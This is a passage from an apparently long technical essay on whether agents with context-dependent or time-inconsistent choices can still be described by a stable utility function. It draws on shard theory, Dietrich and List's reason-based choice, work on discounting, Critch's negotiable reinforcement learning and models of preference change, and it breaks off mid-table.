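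When several shards are active, each can raise or lower the chance that the agent adopts a plan, which is metaphorically called bidding. A shard's bidding power is like a weight, except that it depends on the situation. Further reinforcement can also change the shards, but a change in the situation can change the agent's choices even if the shards stay the same.

Some supporters of the theory think it makes no sense to ask which plan would maximise someone's candy value, because a bundle of rules need not rank plans. But *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, a forum post on quantifying the theory, treats each shard as roughly an expected utility maximiser with its own goal. Without some assumption like this, one could explain any behaviour after the fact by saying that a shard had bid for it.

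The post imagines an agent that moves between rooms and has two shards, one that favours eating doughnuts and one that favours being thin. Their bidding power depends on the agent's surroundings:

| Situation | Doughnut shard | Thinness shard |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut in the room | 10 | 1 |
| Doughnut in the next room | 5 | 1 |
| Mirror in the room | 1 | 10 |
| Nothing remarkable | 1 | 1 |

When several of these apply at once, the agent could add the numbers or multiply them. The post leaves it to experiments to settle which rule to use and whether a second doughnut should count as much as the first. The two rules can lead to different behaviour. Suppose there is a mirror in the room and a doughnut in each of two neighbouring rooms, and both doughnuts count in full. Adding gives the doughnut shard 11 and the thinness shard 12, but multiplying gives them 25 and 10.

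A model like this can be wrong. Suppose we explain a trained system's moves through a maze by saying that one shard favours going to the cheese, another favours the top right corner, and their bidding power depends on how far away the cheese is. According to the post, the model fails if no consistent rule from situations to bids predicts the system's moves, or if the only rule that does is a list of every situation and the move that follows it.

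### A doughnut in the bakery

Suppose an agent has two values, pleasure and health, and adds up their scores with weights that depend on where it is. In a bakery, the weights are 0.7 for pleasure and 0.3 for health. At home, they are 0.4 and 0.6.

| | Pleasure | Health | Total in the bakery | Total at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doughnut | 10 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Salad | 3 | 8 | 2.1 + 2.4 = 4.5 | 1.2 + 4.8 = 6 |

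The agent chooses the doughnut over the salad in the bakery and the salad over the doughnut at home, so no utility function on foods alone fits its choices. A function on pairs of food and place fits them if it assigns each of the four pairs its total. These choices might show only that the agent likes its doughnuts fresh.

But suppose that the agent, while still at home, can order the lunch it will eat in the bakery, and that it can't change the order later. It uses its home weights and orders the salad, by 6 to 4. If it arrives without having ordered, it uses its bakery weights and chooses the doughnut, by 7 to 4.5. In both cases it chooses between eating a doughnut in the bakery and eating a salad in the bakery. A function on pairs of food and place would therefore need

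$$u(\text{salad}, \text{bakery}) > u(\text{doughnut}, \text{bakery}) \quad \text{and} \quad u(\text{doughnut}, \text{bakery}) > u(\text{salad}, \text{bakery}),$$

which is impossible. An agent that simply liked fresh doughnuts would have ordered one.

We can restore the fit by adding a third entry to the domain, for where the agent is when it chooses:

| Food | Where the agent eats it | Where the agent chooses | Utility |
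|---|---|---|---|
| Doughnut | Bakery | Bakery | 7 |
| Salad | Bakery | Bakery | 4.5 |
| Doughnut | Bakery | Home | 4 |
| Salad | Bakery | Home | 6 |

Enlarging the domain makes the claim that the agent has a utility function harder to refute. In this case, the agent is also never in both places when it chooses, so it never compares the first two rows with the last two. We could add 100 to both of the last two utilities without changing any prediction. The table is formally one function, but it contains no more information about the agent's choices than two separate functions would.

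An agent that can foresee its choices may try to avoid some situations. Suppose it can't order ahead, but can decide at home whether to go to the bakery or to a café that serves only soup, which totals 5 with the home weights. It knows that it would choose the doughnut once it was in the bakery, so it compares the soup at 5 with the doughnut at 4 and goes to the café, even though the bakery sells a salad that it ranks above the soup while at home.

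*Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) describes a man with an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he expects that, once he is inside, the attractions of wine will reverse his present preference against drinking. Shard theorists have a similar example of a man who is kind to his wife except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. When he is somewhere else, he avoids the house and tries to get rid of its influence on him.

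Dietrich and List argue that learning can't explain every reversal like the doughnut agent's. If the smell in the bakery gave the agent evidence of how good the doughnuts were, its pleasure score could change while its weights stayed the same. But someone who learns that the doughnuts are good still knows it after going home, while an agent whose weights depend on where it is can switch back and forth every day. We could suppose that the agent learns a different fact each time, but we would then have to credit it with beliefs about an enormous number of finely described options.

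### A fixed ranking beneath changing preferences

An agent's preferences can change with the situation even if they all come from a single ranking. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, suppose that an option has many properties, only some of which motivate the agent at any one time. Those motivating properties, together with a fixed ranking of sets of properties, determine the agent's preferences.

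For example, suppose there are four cakes, each of which is either sweet or plain and either healthy or unhealthy. The agent ranks being both sweet and healthy first, being only healthy second, being only sweet third and being neither last. To compare two cakes, it considers which of its motivating properties each cake has, then compares those two sets in the ranking:

| What motivates the agent | Its preferences among the cakes |
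|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | Sweet and healthy, then plain and healthy, then sweet and unhealthy, then plain and unhealthy |
| Sweetness only | Both sweet cakes tie, ahead of both plain ones |
| Health only | Both healthy cakes tie, ahead of both unhealthy ones |
| Neither | All four tie |

When health and sweetness both motivate the agent, it prefers a plain healthy cake to a sweet unhealthy one, because it ranks health above sweetness. When only sweetness does, it prefers the sweet cake, because the healthy one has no motivating properties. The agent's ranking of sets of properties is the same in both cases.

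Dietrich and List give two axioms that determine when such a ranking exists. They assume that the agent has complete and transitive preferences over the options for each set of properties that could motivate it.

1. If two options have the same motivating properties, the agent is indifferent between them.
2. If more properties come to motivate the agent, but neither of two options has any of the new ones, the agent's preference between those two options doesn't change.

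Suppose also that if two sets of properties could each motivate the agent, then so could the set of properties they have in common. The agent then satisfies both axioms if and only if there is a single ranking $\geq$ of sets of properties such that, for every possible motivating set $M$ and all options $x$ and $y$,

$$x \succsim_M y \iff \{P \in M : x \text{ has } P\} \geq \{P \in M : y \text{ has } P\}.$$

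Here $x \succsim_M y$ means that the agent finds $x$ at least as good as $y$ when $M$ motivates it.

The main step in the proof shows that the agent can't rank two sets of properties differently in different situations. Suppose the motivating properties of $x$ and $y$ are $S$ and $T$ respectively when $M$ motivates the agent, and those of $x'$ and $y'$ are also $S$ and $T$ when another set $M'$ does. Now let only the properties common to $M$ and $M'$ motivate the agent. This removes no property in $S$ or $T$, since $M$ and $M'$ both contain all of them. By the second axiom, the agent's preference between $x$ and $y$ is the same as under $M$, and its preference between $x'$ and $y'$ is the same as under $M'$. The options $x$ and $x'$ now have the same motivating properties, as do $y$ and $y'$, so by the first axiom the agent is indifferent between $x$ and $x'$ and between $y$ and $y'$. By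 transitivity, it must rank $x$ against $y$ the same way as $x'$ against $y'$.

The second axiom is easier to doubt. Dietrich and List discuss someone who prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant that serves no alcohol. He then starts to care whether there is Bordeaux with dinner. This makes him more sophisticated about food in general, and he now prefers the vegan restaurant, although neither place serves wine. Dietrich and List reply that a second property, sophisticated food, must have started to motivate him too. That may well be right, but we need independent evidence about what motivates him, just as we do when we add attributes to make a sum fit.

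Behaviour can change greatly even when the ranking is fixed. Suppose two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player always prefers the outcome with the larger sum of the payoffs that motivate them. If only their own payoff motivates them, they prefer to defect whatever the other player does (3 to 2 if the other cooperates, 1 to 0 if the other defects). If both payoffs motivate them, they prefer to cooperate whatever the other player does (4 to 3 if the other cooperates, 3 to 2 if the other defects).

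### When the fixed ranking is a utility function

If the fixed ranking is complete and transitive and there are finitely many properties, we can give each set of properties a number. The agent then has a stable utility function, but it applies to sets of motivating properties instead of cakes. We can think of each set as an option the way the agent perceives it. For example, someone who sees no difference between a latte and a flat white is indifferent between them, but may prefer one after noticing a difference.

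However, the two axioms don't guarantee that the ranking is transitive. Dietrich and List give an example with three cars. The Hummer is fast and big, the Beetle is fast and environmentally friendly, and the Hybrid is big and environmentally friendly.

| What motivates the agent | Its preferences among the cars | What this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and size | Hummer, Beetle, Hybrid | Speed alone ranks above size alone |
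| Size and environment | Hybrid, Hummer, Beetle | Size alone ranks above environment alone |
| Speed and environment | Beetle, Hybrid, Hummer | Environment alone ranks above speed alone |

The agent's preferences among the cars are transitive in each row, but the ranking of properties forms a cycle, so no utility function on sets of properties fits it. The agent is still stable in the sense that the same ranking generates all its preferences.

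The cycle is possible because every car has exactly two of the three properties. When all three properties motivate the agent, it never has to compare a car that is only fast with one that is only big or only environmentally friendly. If such cars existed, its transitive preferences among them would rule out the cycle. Dietrich and List prove that the fixed ranking can always be complete and transitive if, for every consistent set of properties, some option has exactly those properties. Their proof also requires a mild condition on which sets of properties can motivate the agent, which holds if all the properties could motivate it at once.

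The doughnut agent doesn't quite fit this theory, because pleasure and health both matter to it in the bakery and at home. Dietrich and List's *A model of non-informational preference change* treats options as points in a multidimensional space, which suits graded scores better. But in that model, too, only some of the dimensions shape the agent's preferences, whereas the doughnut agent's weights shift while every dimension still counts.

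We can get similar behaviour by adding a property that motivates the agent only in the bakery. Suppose sweetness is worth 4, health is worth 6 and smelling of fresh baking is worth 3. The doughnut is sweet and smells of baking, while the salad is only healthy. At home, only sweetness and health motivate the agent, so it prefers the salad by 6 to 4. In the bakery, the smell also motivates it, so it prefers the doughnut by 7 to 6. The worth of each property never changes, so this agent has a stable utility function on sets of properties.

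### One function or a function for each situation

We can describe an agent whose choices depend on the situation by giving it a different utility function in each situation, or a single one that takes the situation into account. In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, Dietrich and List (2016) distinguish two corresponding kinds of motivation. In the first, the situation changes which properties motivate the agent. For example, being in a bakery might make someone stop thinking about health. In the second, the same properties always motivate the agent, but they include facts about the situation or about how an option relates to it. For example, a polite guest might always care about not taking the last apple in the bowl.

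The two kinds of motivation can produce the same choices. One of Dietrich and List's examples is a man who doesn't care which fruit he gets unless the bowl contains a chocolate-covered one. If it does, the smell makes him hungry and he takes the largest fruit he can. We could say that size motivates him only when there is chocolate, or that size and the presence of chocolate always motivate him, but he is indifferent to size when there is no chocolate and prefers larger fruit when there is.

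Dietrich and List prove that whenever changes in the motivating properties can explain an agent's choices, an explanation of the second kind, in which the motivating properties never change, can explain them too. The reverse isn't always true if we limit which properties the explanation can use. Suppose the polite guest is offered two small apples and one small banana, and takes an apple because the banana is the last of its kind. If size is the only property of the fruit itself that we allow, we can't explain this choice by changing which sizes motivate the guest, since all three pieces are small.

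So we can't show that an agent lacks a single function of this kind just by watching it choose differently in different situations. But the function may describe the agent's psychology badly. To keep the motivating properties constant, we may have to include every property that ever matters and every feature of the situation that affects what matters. This seems wrong for someone who has forgotten about health. Dietrich and List suggest using other evidence, such as what people say motivates them or how their brains respond to particular properties. They also recommend simpler explanations, but simplicity may not settle the question, because an explanation with few motivating properties may need them to change often.

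### Predicting choices in a new situation

Suppose the doughnut agent goes to a party for the first time and finds doughnuts and salad. If we have one set of weights for the bakery and another for home, we have none for the party. A single function whose domain includes places has no values for the party either. If places are treated only as labels, we can't use either description to predict what the agent will choose.

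To predict the agent's choice, we need to know what about the bakery changes the weights. Perhaps the smell of doughnuts raises the weight on pleasure from 0.4 to 0.7, or perhaps being away from home does. Both hypotheses fit what we have seen so far. If the doughnuts at the party are in a sealed box, the first hypothesis predicts that the agent will choose the salad, and the second predicts that it will choose a doughnut. We could also test the hypotheses by sealing the bakery's doughnuts.

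Dietrich and List describe more and less cautious ways to extend an explanation of an agent's choices to new situations. The most cautious allows a prediction only if the options have the same properties as those in some earlier situation, including all the properties of the situation in the model. The boldest ignores features of the situation that have never affected what motivates the agent. This allows more predictions, but they can fail if a new feature matters. For example, if we have never seen the agent choose when luxury goods were on offer, we can't tell whether their presence changes what it cares about.

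The two descriptions can also differ in how much they let us predict about a situation we have observed only once. Suppose we know how the agent ranks the four cakes at home, where both sweetness and health motivate it. In a bakery, we see it choose the sweet unhealthy cake over the plain healthy one. If the bakery only changes which of the two properties motivate the agent, and we rule out indifference between these two cakes, then only sweetness motivates it there. We can then predict its preference between any two of the four cakes in the bakery. For example, it will prefer either sweet cake to either plain one, and won't care whether a sweet cake is healthy.

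If we instead include the bakery in a single utility function, we learn from the same observation only that "sweet, in a bakery" ranks above "healthy, in a bakery". We still don't know where "sweet and healthy, in a bakery" ranks, and what we learned at home doesn't help unless we also assume something about how the bakery affects the ranking.

The first description predicts more, but its predictions may be wrong. If the bakery only reduces the weight on health, as it does for the doughnut agent, the agent will still prefer a healthy cake to an unhealthy one when both are equally pleasant. We can check this by offering it that choice.

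With graded weights, one observation usually leaves a range of predictions possible. When the doughnut agent chooses the doughnut over the salad, we learn only that its weight on pleasure in the bakery is more than 8/15, or about 0.53. Suppose the bakery also sells a fruit tart that scores 9 for pleasure and 2 for health. The agent will prefer the doughnut to the tart if its weight on pleasure is above 2/3, and the tart if it is below. We would have to see it make that choice, or a similar one, to know which it prefers.

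## Why can unchanging values produce choices that change with time?

The doughnut agent reversed its preference because its weights changed when it entered the bakery. An agent whose values and weights stay the same can also reverse a preference just because time passes, if its values discount the future at different rates. Something similar happens if its values come with different beliefs about the future.

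### Two values with different discount rates

A discount factor is the fraction of a reward's worth that remains when the reward comes one step later. Suppose an agent has two equally weighted values, a patient one with a discount factor of 0.9 and an impatient one with a discount factor of 0.5. A unit of reward counts equally for both. To work out what a later unit is worth now, the agent averages the two discounted amounts:

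| Steps until the reward | Patient value | Impatient value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.427 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.063 | 0.359 |

At step 0, the agent can plan to take either 1 unit at step 3 or 1.3 units at step 4. It values the smaller reward at 0.427 and the larger one at 1.3 × 0.359 = 0.467, so it plans to wait for the larger one. But at step 3, the smaller reward is immediate and worth 1, while the larger one is still a step away and worth 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, so the agent takes the smaller one.

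Each value ranks the rewards the same way at every step. The patient value favours waiting, since 1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17 is more than 1, and the impatient value favours not waiting, since 1.3 × 0.5 = 0.65 is less than 1. At step 3, waiting gains 0.17 on the patient value and loses 0.35 on the impatient one. At step 0, discounting shrinks the gain to 0.124 and the loss to 0.044, so the gain is larger.

Economists call this time inconsistency, and the classic paper on it is Strotz (1955), *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. Letting utility depend on when a reward arrives doesn't make the function stable, because the agent ranks the same two dated rewards differently at step 0 and at step 3. As with the lunch order, utility would also have to depend on when the agent chooses.

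An agent that doesn't foresee the reversal can lose by its own standard. Suppose it could have 0.45 units at step 0 instead of either later reward. It would turn them down because it expects a reward worth 0.467, but then end up with one worth 0.427. In Strotz's model of consistent planning, an agent considers only plans it will actually follow, so it would take the 0.45 units. *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) gives identifying conditions for this model.

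The average discount factor makes the agent more patient about distant rewards than near ones. Delaying a reward from now to the next step leaves 70% of its worth, but delaying it from step 3 to step 4 leaves 84%. This percentage approaches 90 for more distant rewards, because the impatient value contributes very little to the sum. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that every weighted sum of values that differ only in their discount factors favours the present in this way, provided at least two values with different factors have positive weights. With very many values whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a reward $t$ steps away is worth $1/(1+t)$ of its immediate worth. This is the hyperbolic curve that economists often use to model people who favour immediate rewards.

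### Why the agent can't keep both its weights and its plans

Pitis gives an example in which the reversals never stop. Each day, an agent either works or plays. A day of play yields 0.5 on a value with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work yields 0.3 on a value with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds up the discounted amounts:

| Plan | Total |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
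| Play today, then work every day | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start working tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same totals, so it plays again. It ends up playing every day, the worst of the four plans.

Pitis asks whether a better way of combining values could avoid this. He considers rankings of prospects, where a prospect is a starting state together with a policy to follow from there. How the agent reached the starting state makes no difference to the rankings. He then assumes the following:

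1. Each value's ranking satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and so does the agent's overall ranking.
2. Each ranking is dynamically consistent, which means that it ranks policies for tomorrow the same way today as it will tomorrow.
3. If two prospects tie on every value, the agent is indifferent between them.
4. The rule works for any values that satisfy the first two assumptions, and every value can affect the result.

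Pitis proves that no rule satisfies all four, provided there are at least three policies, none of which is a random mixture of the others.

The proof calculates the same quantity in two ways. The first two assumptions imply that the two values and the overall ranking have discount factors $\gamma_1$, $\gamma_2$ and $\gamma$. Harsanyi's theorem implies that the values also have fixed weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. If two policies for tomorrow tie on the first value but differ by $d$ on the second, the overall difference between them tomorrow will be $w_2 d$. We can find the difference today by discounting the overall difference, which gives $\gamma w_2 d$, or by discounting the second value's difference and then weighting it, which gives $w_2 \gamma_2 d$. The two results must be equal, so $\gamma = \gamma_2$. If the policies tie on the second value instead, we get $\gamma = \gamma_1$, which contradicts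 $\gamma = \gamma_2$ when the values have different discount factors.

The proof requires the weights to be the same today and tomorrow. Pitis shows that all the assumptions can hold if the weights depend on the agent's history. At each step, the agent multiplies each value's weight by that value's discount factor. In the example, both weights start at 1, and after the first day play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Another day of play would now gain 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but putting off work for a day would lose 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The agent therefore works, as it planned to.

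An action's reward now depends on the past, so it isn't Markov. But the agent needs to remember only one extra number per value, the running product of that value's discount factors, rather than its whole history. If the discount factors are constant, as they are here, the agent only needs to track how much time has passed.

Jackson and Yariv, whose paper came out in a journal in 2015, reach a similar conclusion about groups without using lotteries. The members of the group all consume the same stream of goods, and they could be people or motives within one person. Each member has a discount factor and a smooth, increasing utility function for the goods consumed in a single period. The group has a smooth utility function for whole streams, which must satisfy two conditions:

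- If every member prefers one stream to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two streams doesn't change when we put the same period in front of both, and doesn't depend on what the streams provide in periods when they are identical.

Jackson and Yariv prove that if the members all have different discount factors, the group's ranking must be the same as one member's.

By a theorem that the economist Tjalling Koopmans proved in 1960, the second condition implies that the group has a single discount factor. The rest of the proof shows that this must be some member's discount factor, because any other would violate the first condition. Suppose the agent with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 uses 0.7 as a compromise. We offer it a change that adds 0.47 units now, removes 1.4 units at the next step and adds 1 unit at the step after that. With a discount factor of $\delta$, the change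 is worth $0.47 - 1.4\delta + \delta^2$:

| Discount factor | Worth of the change |
|---|---|
| 0.9 (patient value) | 0.47 − 1.26 + 0.81 = 0.02 |
| 0.5 (impatient value) | 0.47 − 0.70 + 0.25 = 0.02 |
| 0.7 (the agent) | 0.47 − 0.98 + 0.49 = −0.02 |

The agent rejects a change that both of its values favour. Jackson and Yariv construct such a change for any compromise between the discount factors of a group's members. They use a similar argument to show that the group's single-period utility must also match that of the member whose discount factor it uses.

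A majority vote wouldn't solve the problem. Jackson and Yariv show that if at least three members differ only in their discount factors, and no majority shares the same factor, majority vote produces a cycle among some streams.

### How moving the weights keeps the plan

An early abstract of the paper, *Collective Time Preferences*, concludes that a decision maker with several "personalities" must be time inconsistent. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, disagree, because they think Jackson and Yariv use too strong a definition of time consistency. They distinguish three properties:

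- Time consistency: if a plan is best now, continuing with it will be best later.
- Time invariance: the agent ranks the options ahead of it in the same way whenever it considers them.
- Stationarity: at any given time, delaying two options equally doesn't change how the agent ranks them.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. The agent that takes 1 unit at step 3 satisfies only time invariance. It always prefers 1 unit now to 1.3 units at the next step, but its ranking changes when both are three steps further away. According to Millner and Heal, Jackson and Yariv show that a group can't satisfy stationarity if every member's preferences count, but they must also assume time invariance to conclude that the group is time inconsistent. Pitis makes a similar assumption when he ignores how the agent reached its starting state.

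If the agent gives up time invariance, it can keep its plans while both values still count. Millner and Heal prove that the weight of each value after $t$ steps must then be proportional to its starting weight times its discount factor to the power $t$. For our agent at step 3, this gives 0.5 × 0.729 = 0.3645 for the patient value and 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.0625 for the impatient one. Scaled to sum to 1, these are about 0.854 and 0.146. The larger reward is now worth 0.854 × 1.17 + 0.146 × 0.65 = 1.09, so the agent waits for it.

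The agent will wait in this case as long as the patient value has a weight above about 0.673. But unless that weight is 0.854, the agent will rank some other pairs of options differently at step 3 than it did at step 0.

An agent whose weights move in this way has a stable utility function for whole streams of rewards. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the function is

$$U = 0.5\sum_t 0.9^t\, r_t + 0.5\sum_t 0.5^t\, r_t.$$

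The weights stay at 0.5 because the formula always discounts from step 0. They appear to move only if we restart the discounting at each step. So an observer who sees the agent give more and more weight to its patient value could wrongly conclude that its utility function is changing. The function would change if the agent itself restarted the discounting at each step and kept the weights equal.

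Jackson and Yariv also report an experiment in which people chose streams of payments for others. The experimenters gave the recipients different discount factors by making tokens of some colours worth less to some recipients than to others. By Jackson and Yariv's definition, three-quarters of the choosers were biased towards the present and fewer than 2% were time consistent. Millner and Heal object that nobody could revise a choice later. For example, people chose between 105 tokens in the first period and 160 in the second, then between 105 in the second and 160 in the third. Someone who takes the 105 tokens in the first case and the 160 in the second violates stationarity, but this doesn't show that they would abandon a plan.

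### Values with different beliefs

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), the mathematician Andrew Critch worked out what replaces Harsanyi's theorem when values come with different beliefs. His result is about a machine that acts for several parties, but it also applies to an agent whose values each come with their own beliefs, perhaps because its parts make separate predictions.

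Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate the result with a cake. Alice and Bob own a robot that will either split the cake between them or give all of it to one of them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Suppose the robot will see a coin toss first. Alice thinks heads has a probability of 0.8, and Bob thinks it has a probability of 0.2. If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice after heads and to Bob after tails, each of them expects 0.8 × 30 = 24. Both therefore prefer the bet, although neither cares about the coin. (In the original example they disagree about the colour of the cake, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so each expects 27 from the bet.)

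A robot with fixed weights won't carry out the bet. Suppose it gives Alice and Bob equal weight. Before the toss, it prefers the bet, which averages 24, to splitting the cake, which averages 20. After the toss, giving someone the whole cake averages only 15, so it splits the cake. This is the same kind of reversal as with the two discount rates. Other fixed weights don't help. If Alice's weight is below 1/3, Bob always gets the whole cake, and if it is above 2/3, Alice always does. Critch and Russell also check that the robot can't achieve the bet by breaking ties according to what it sees.

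To carry out the bet, the robot has to multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what happened. The weights start at 0.5 each. After heads, Alice's becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, a ratio of 4 to 1, so Alice has 80% of the total weight. Giving her the whole cake now scores 24 and splitting it scores 20, so she gets all of it. If the parties had the same beliefs about a second toss as about the first, another head would make the ratio 16 to 1, and a tail would make the weights equal again.

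The general theorem is about policies that are Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy is better for one party without being worse for another, when each party judges by its own beliefs. A policy $\pi$ is Pareto optimal if and only if there are starting weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ such that, after each history $h$, it chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$w_1 P_1(o)\, \mathbb{E}_1[U_1 \mid h, a] + w_2 P_2(o)\, \mathbb{E}_2[U_2 \mid h, a].$$

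Here $P_1(o)$ and $P_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the parties gave to everything the machine has observed, given its actions so far. Each expectation uses one party's beliefs and assumes that the machine continues to follow $\pi$.

The proof lets the machine choose randomly between policies, so the pairs of expected utilities it can achieve form a convex shape, and each point on the efficient edge maximises some weighted sum of the two utilities. We can then treat the weights as the probabilities that a hidden coin picks Alice or Bob, where the coin determines whose view of the world is true and whose utility counts. Maximising the weighted sum is the same as maximising expected utility in this imaginary problem, so the machine should update the probabilities by Bayes' rule. If the parties have the same beliefs, every observation multiplies both weights by the same number, and we get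 Harsanyi's fixed weights.

As with discounting, a stable utility function can describe a robot whose weights change. If the function's domain includes the result of the coin flip, it can rank giving the cake to Alice highest after heads and giving it to Bob highest after tails. An observer who ignored the coin would think the robot changes how much it values each person.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the idea in a small grid world. One party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that moves fail 20% of the time because the ground is slippery. When moves actually did always succeed, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. Each success multiplies the first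 party's relative weight by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so eight successes multiply it by about 6. When the ground was slippery, the first move failed. The first party had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

### What the repairs cost

The agent could use one discount factor for all its values, though Pitis leaves open whether there is an objective one it ought to use. In his example of work and play, any shared discount factor would make the agent play every day, because a day of play yields 0.5 and a day of work only 0.3. Work is worth choosing only because its future rewards are discounted less. The agent would be consistent, but it would lose all the value from work in the original plan. The compromise of 0.7 in the earlier example has a different problem, since it can make the agent reject a change that is an improvement by both values.

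Using the same beliefs for every value removes the reason to bet. Alice and Bob then each give up an expected gain of 4, judged by their original beliefs. But if the coin is fair, the bet is worth only 15 to each of them, less than the 20 they get from splitting the cake. So it seems better to settle the disagreement when evidence can settle it. Pitis also recommends trying to unify the beliefs, since bargaining over them gives a worse result when the agent knows more than the parties do. The theorem about shifting weights assumes that this process is already over and that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

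The remaining repair is to remember the weights and keep adjusting them. This preserves the plan, but some values lose nearly all their influence. After ten steps, the impatient value in the first example has about 0.3% of the total weight. If something happens that a value's beliefs had ruled out, that value loses its weight permanently. Desai and colleagues worry that a party in this position would want to stop cooperating. One referee, in the reviews NIPS published with the paper (2018), doubted that people would accept such a policy, because they often prefer a fair result to an efficient one. The referee also doubted that people could state their beliefs precisely enough, or would want to.

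Millner and Heal argue that a loss of influence can be fair. In their example, the twins Ada and Bertha inherit equal shares of a fortune. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of hers and Bertha has saved most of hers. A planner with fixed weights would take some of Bertha's money and give it to Ada, which seems unfair because Ada has already enjoyed her share. This is a good reason to reduce the weight of an impatient value that was satisfied early. The reason is weaker when the agent has had nothing to enjoy in the meantime, as in the choice between 1 unit at step 3 and 1.3 units at step 4.

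Pitis proposes letting the memory of past weights fade by making each new weight a mixture of the adjusted weight and the original one. In the work and play example, the agent works whenever the weight on play is less than 0.6 times the weight on work. Suppose we scale the weights so that work's weight stays at 1, and make each new weight 95% adjusted and 5% original. Play's weight falls to about 0.58 after the first day and settles at about 0.11, instead of approaching zero. The agent still plays on the first day and works from then on, but play keeps enough weight to affect later choices in which the agent can gain more play by giving up only a little work.

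## What happens when learning alters the values themselves?

An agent that adjusts its weights by a fixed rule can keep one utility function. Experience can also change an agent's values in ways that don't follow any rule it already had. But many apparent changes in values are only changes in belief, so we need a way to tell the two apart.

### Changed beliefs and changed values

Suppose someone who likes meat can have dinner at Ann's or at Ben's. Ann serves meat three times out of four, and Ben never does. Dinner at Ann's has a utility of 8 with meat and 4 without, and dinner at Ben's has a utility of 6. The expected utility of going to Ann's is 7, so they go there.

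They might come to prefer Ben's because they hear that Ann has no meat tonight. Or they might start to care about animals, which takes 5 off the utility of every meal with meat:

| | Ann's tonight | Ann's with meat guaranteed | Ben's |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| After hearing that Ann has no meat | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| After starting to care about animals | 2.25 + 1 = 3.25 | 3 | 6 |

A change in beliefs and a change in values lead to the same choice tonight. We can tell them apart by offering another evening at Ann's with meat guaranteed. Someone whose beliefs changed will accept, while someone whose values changed will still go to Ben's. More generally, we should ask the person to rank outcomes described so fully that no relevant fact is left to learn. The person's values have changed if that ranking has changed.

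New information can change a person's values as well as their beliefs, so checking whether they have received any isn't enough to tell which changed. A letter about a death might end someone's love of parties without telling them anything about parties.

*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2008) compares three accounts of such changes. In classical conditioning, only the agent's information changes, as when the dinner guest learns that Ann has no meat. In Jeffrey conditioning, the agent's prior beliefs can change too. For example, a half-heard remark might lower the guest's probability that Ann has meat from 0.75 to 0.2 without making anything certain, and dinner at Ann's would then be worth 4.8. In generalised conditioning, the agent's fundamental desires can also change.

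To write down the last model, let $V$ be the agent's old utilities, and let $W$ and $Q$ be its new utilities and probabilities. The change starts with some set of possibilities $\alpha_i$, here meat and no meat. The new utility of any option $\beta$ is then

$$W(\beta) = \sum_i Q(\alpha_i \mid \beta)\,\big[V(\beta \wedge \alpha_i) + W(\alpha_i) - V(\alpha_i)\big].$$

For dinner at Ann's, this gives 0.75 × (8 − 5) + 0.25 × (4 + 0) = 3.25. The formula works only if the utility of every meat dinner changes by the same amount. If a meat dinner at a third friend's house was worth 7, it must now be worth 2. If the person now values it at 6 instead, we have divided the possibilities wrongly and perhaps should have separated beef from fish.

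The formula describes how the agent's other preferences should change once it cares about animals, but not what will make it care. In *The kinematics of belief and desire*, Bradley (2007) treats preference change as a matter of judgement rather than a mechanical result of basic desires and new information.

In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff objects, among other things, that Bradley's model is unrealistic and disregards information about incomplete preferences. The formula needs a utility for every possibility from the start, so it can't describe someone who had no preference and then forms one. Bradley later models an undecided agent as a group of imaginary agents with different utilities. Some members of the group drop out as the agent makes up its mind.

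### The case for unchanging tastes

The economists Stigler and Becker (1977) argue in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* that we can explain behaviour without assuming that tastes change. They treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes. They admit that nobody can prove this assumption directly, but argue that attributing new behaviour to a new taste ends the inquiry, whereas searching for a hidden price can lead to predictions.

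Stigler and Becker take one example from Alfred Marshall, who wrote that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. They suppose that people want music appreciation, which listeners produce from time and skill. Past listening builds up the skill, which Stigler and Becker call consumption capital, so experienced listeners need less time to produce each unit of appreciation.

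We can see how this works with a simple utility function. Suppose a listener has 10 free hours a week, gets appreciation $M$ equal to hours of listening times skill, and has $Z$ hours left for everything else. Their utility is always $\sqrt{M} + \sqrt{Z}$. With a skill of $s$, the best number of hours to listen is $10s/(1+s)$:

| Skill | Hours of listening | Appreciation |
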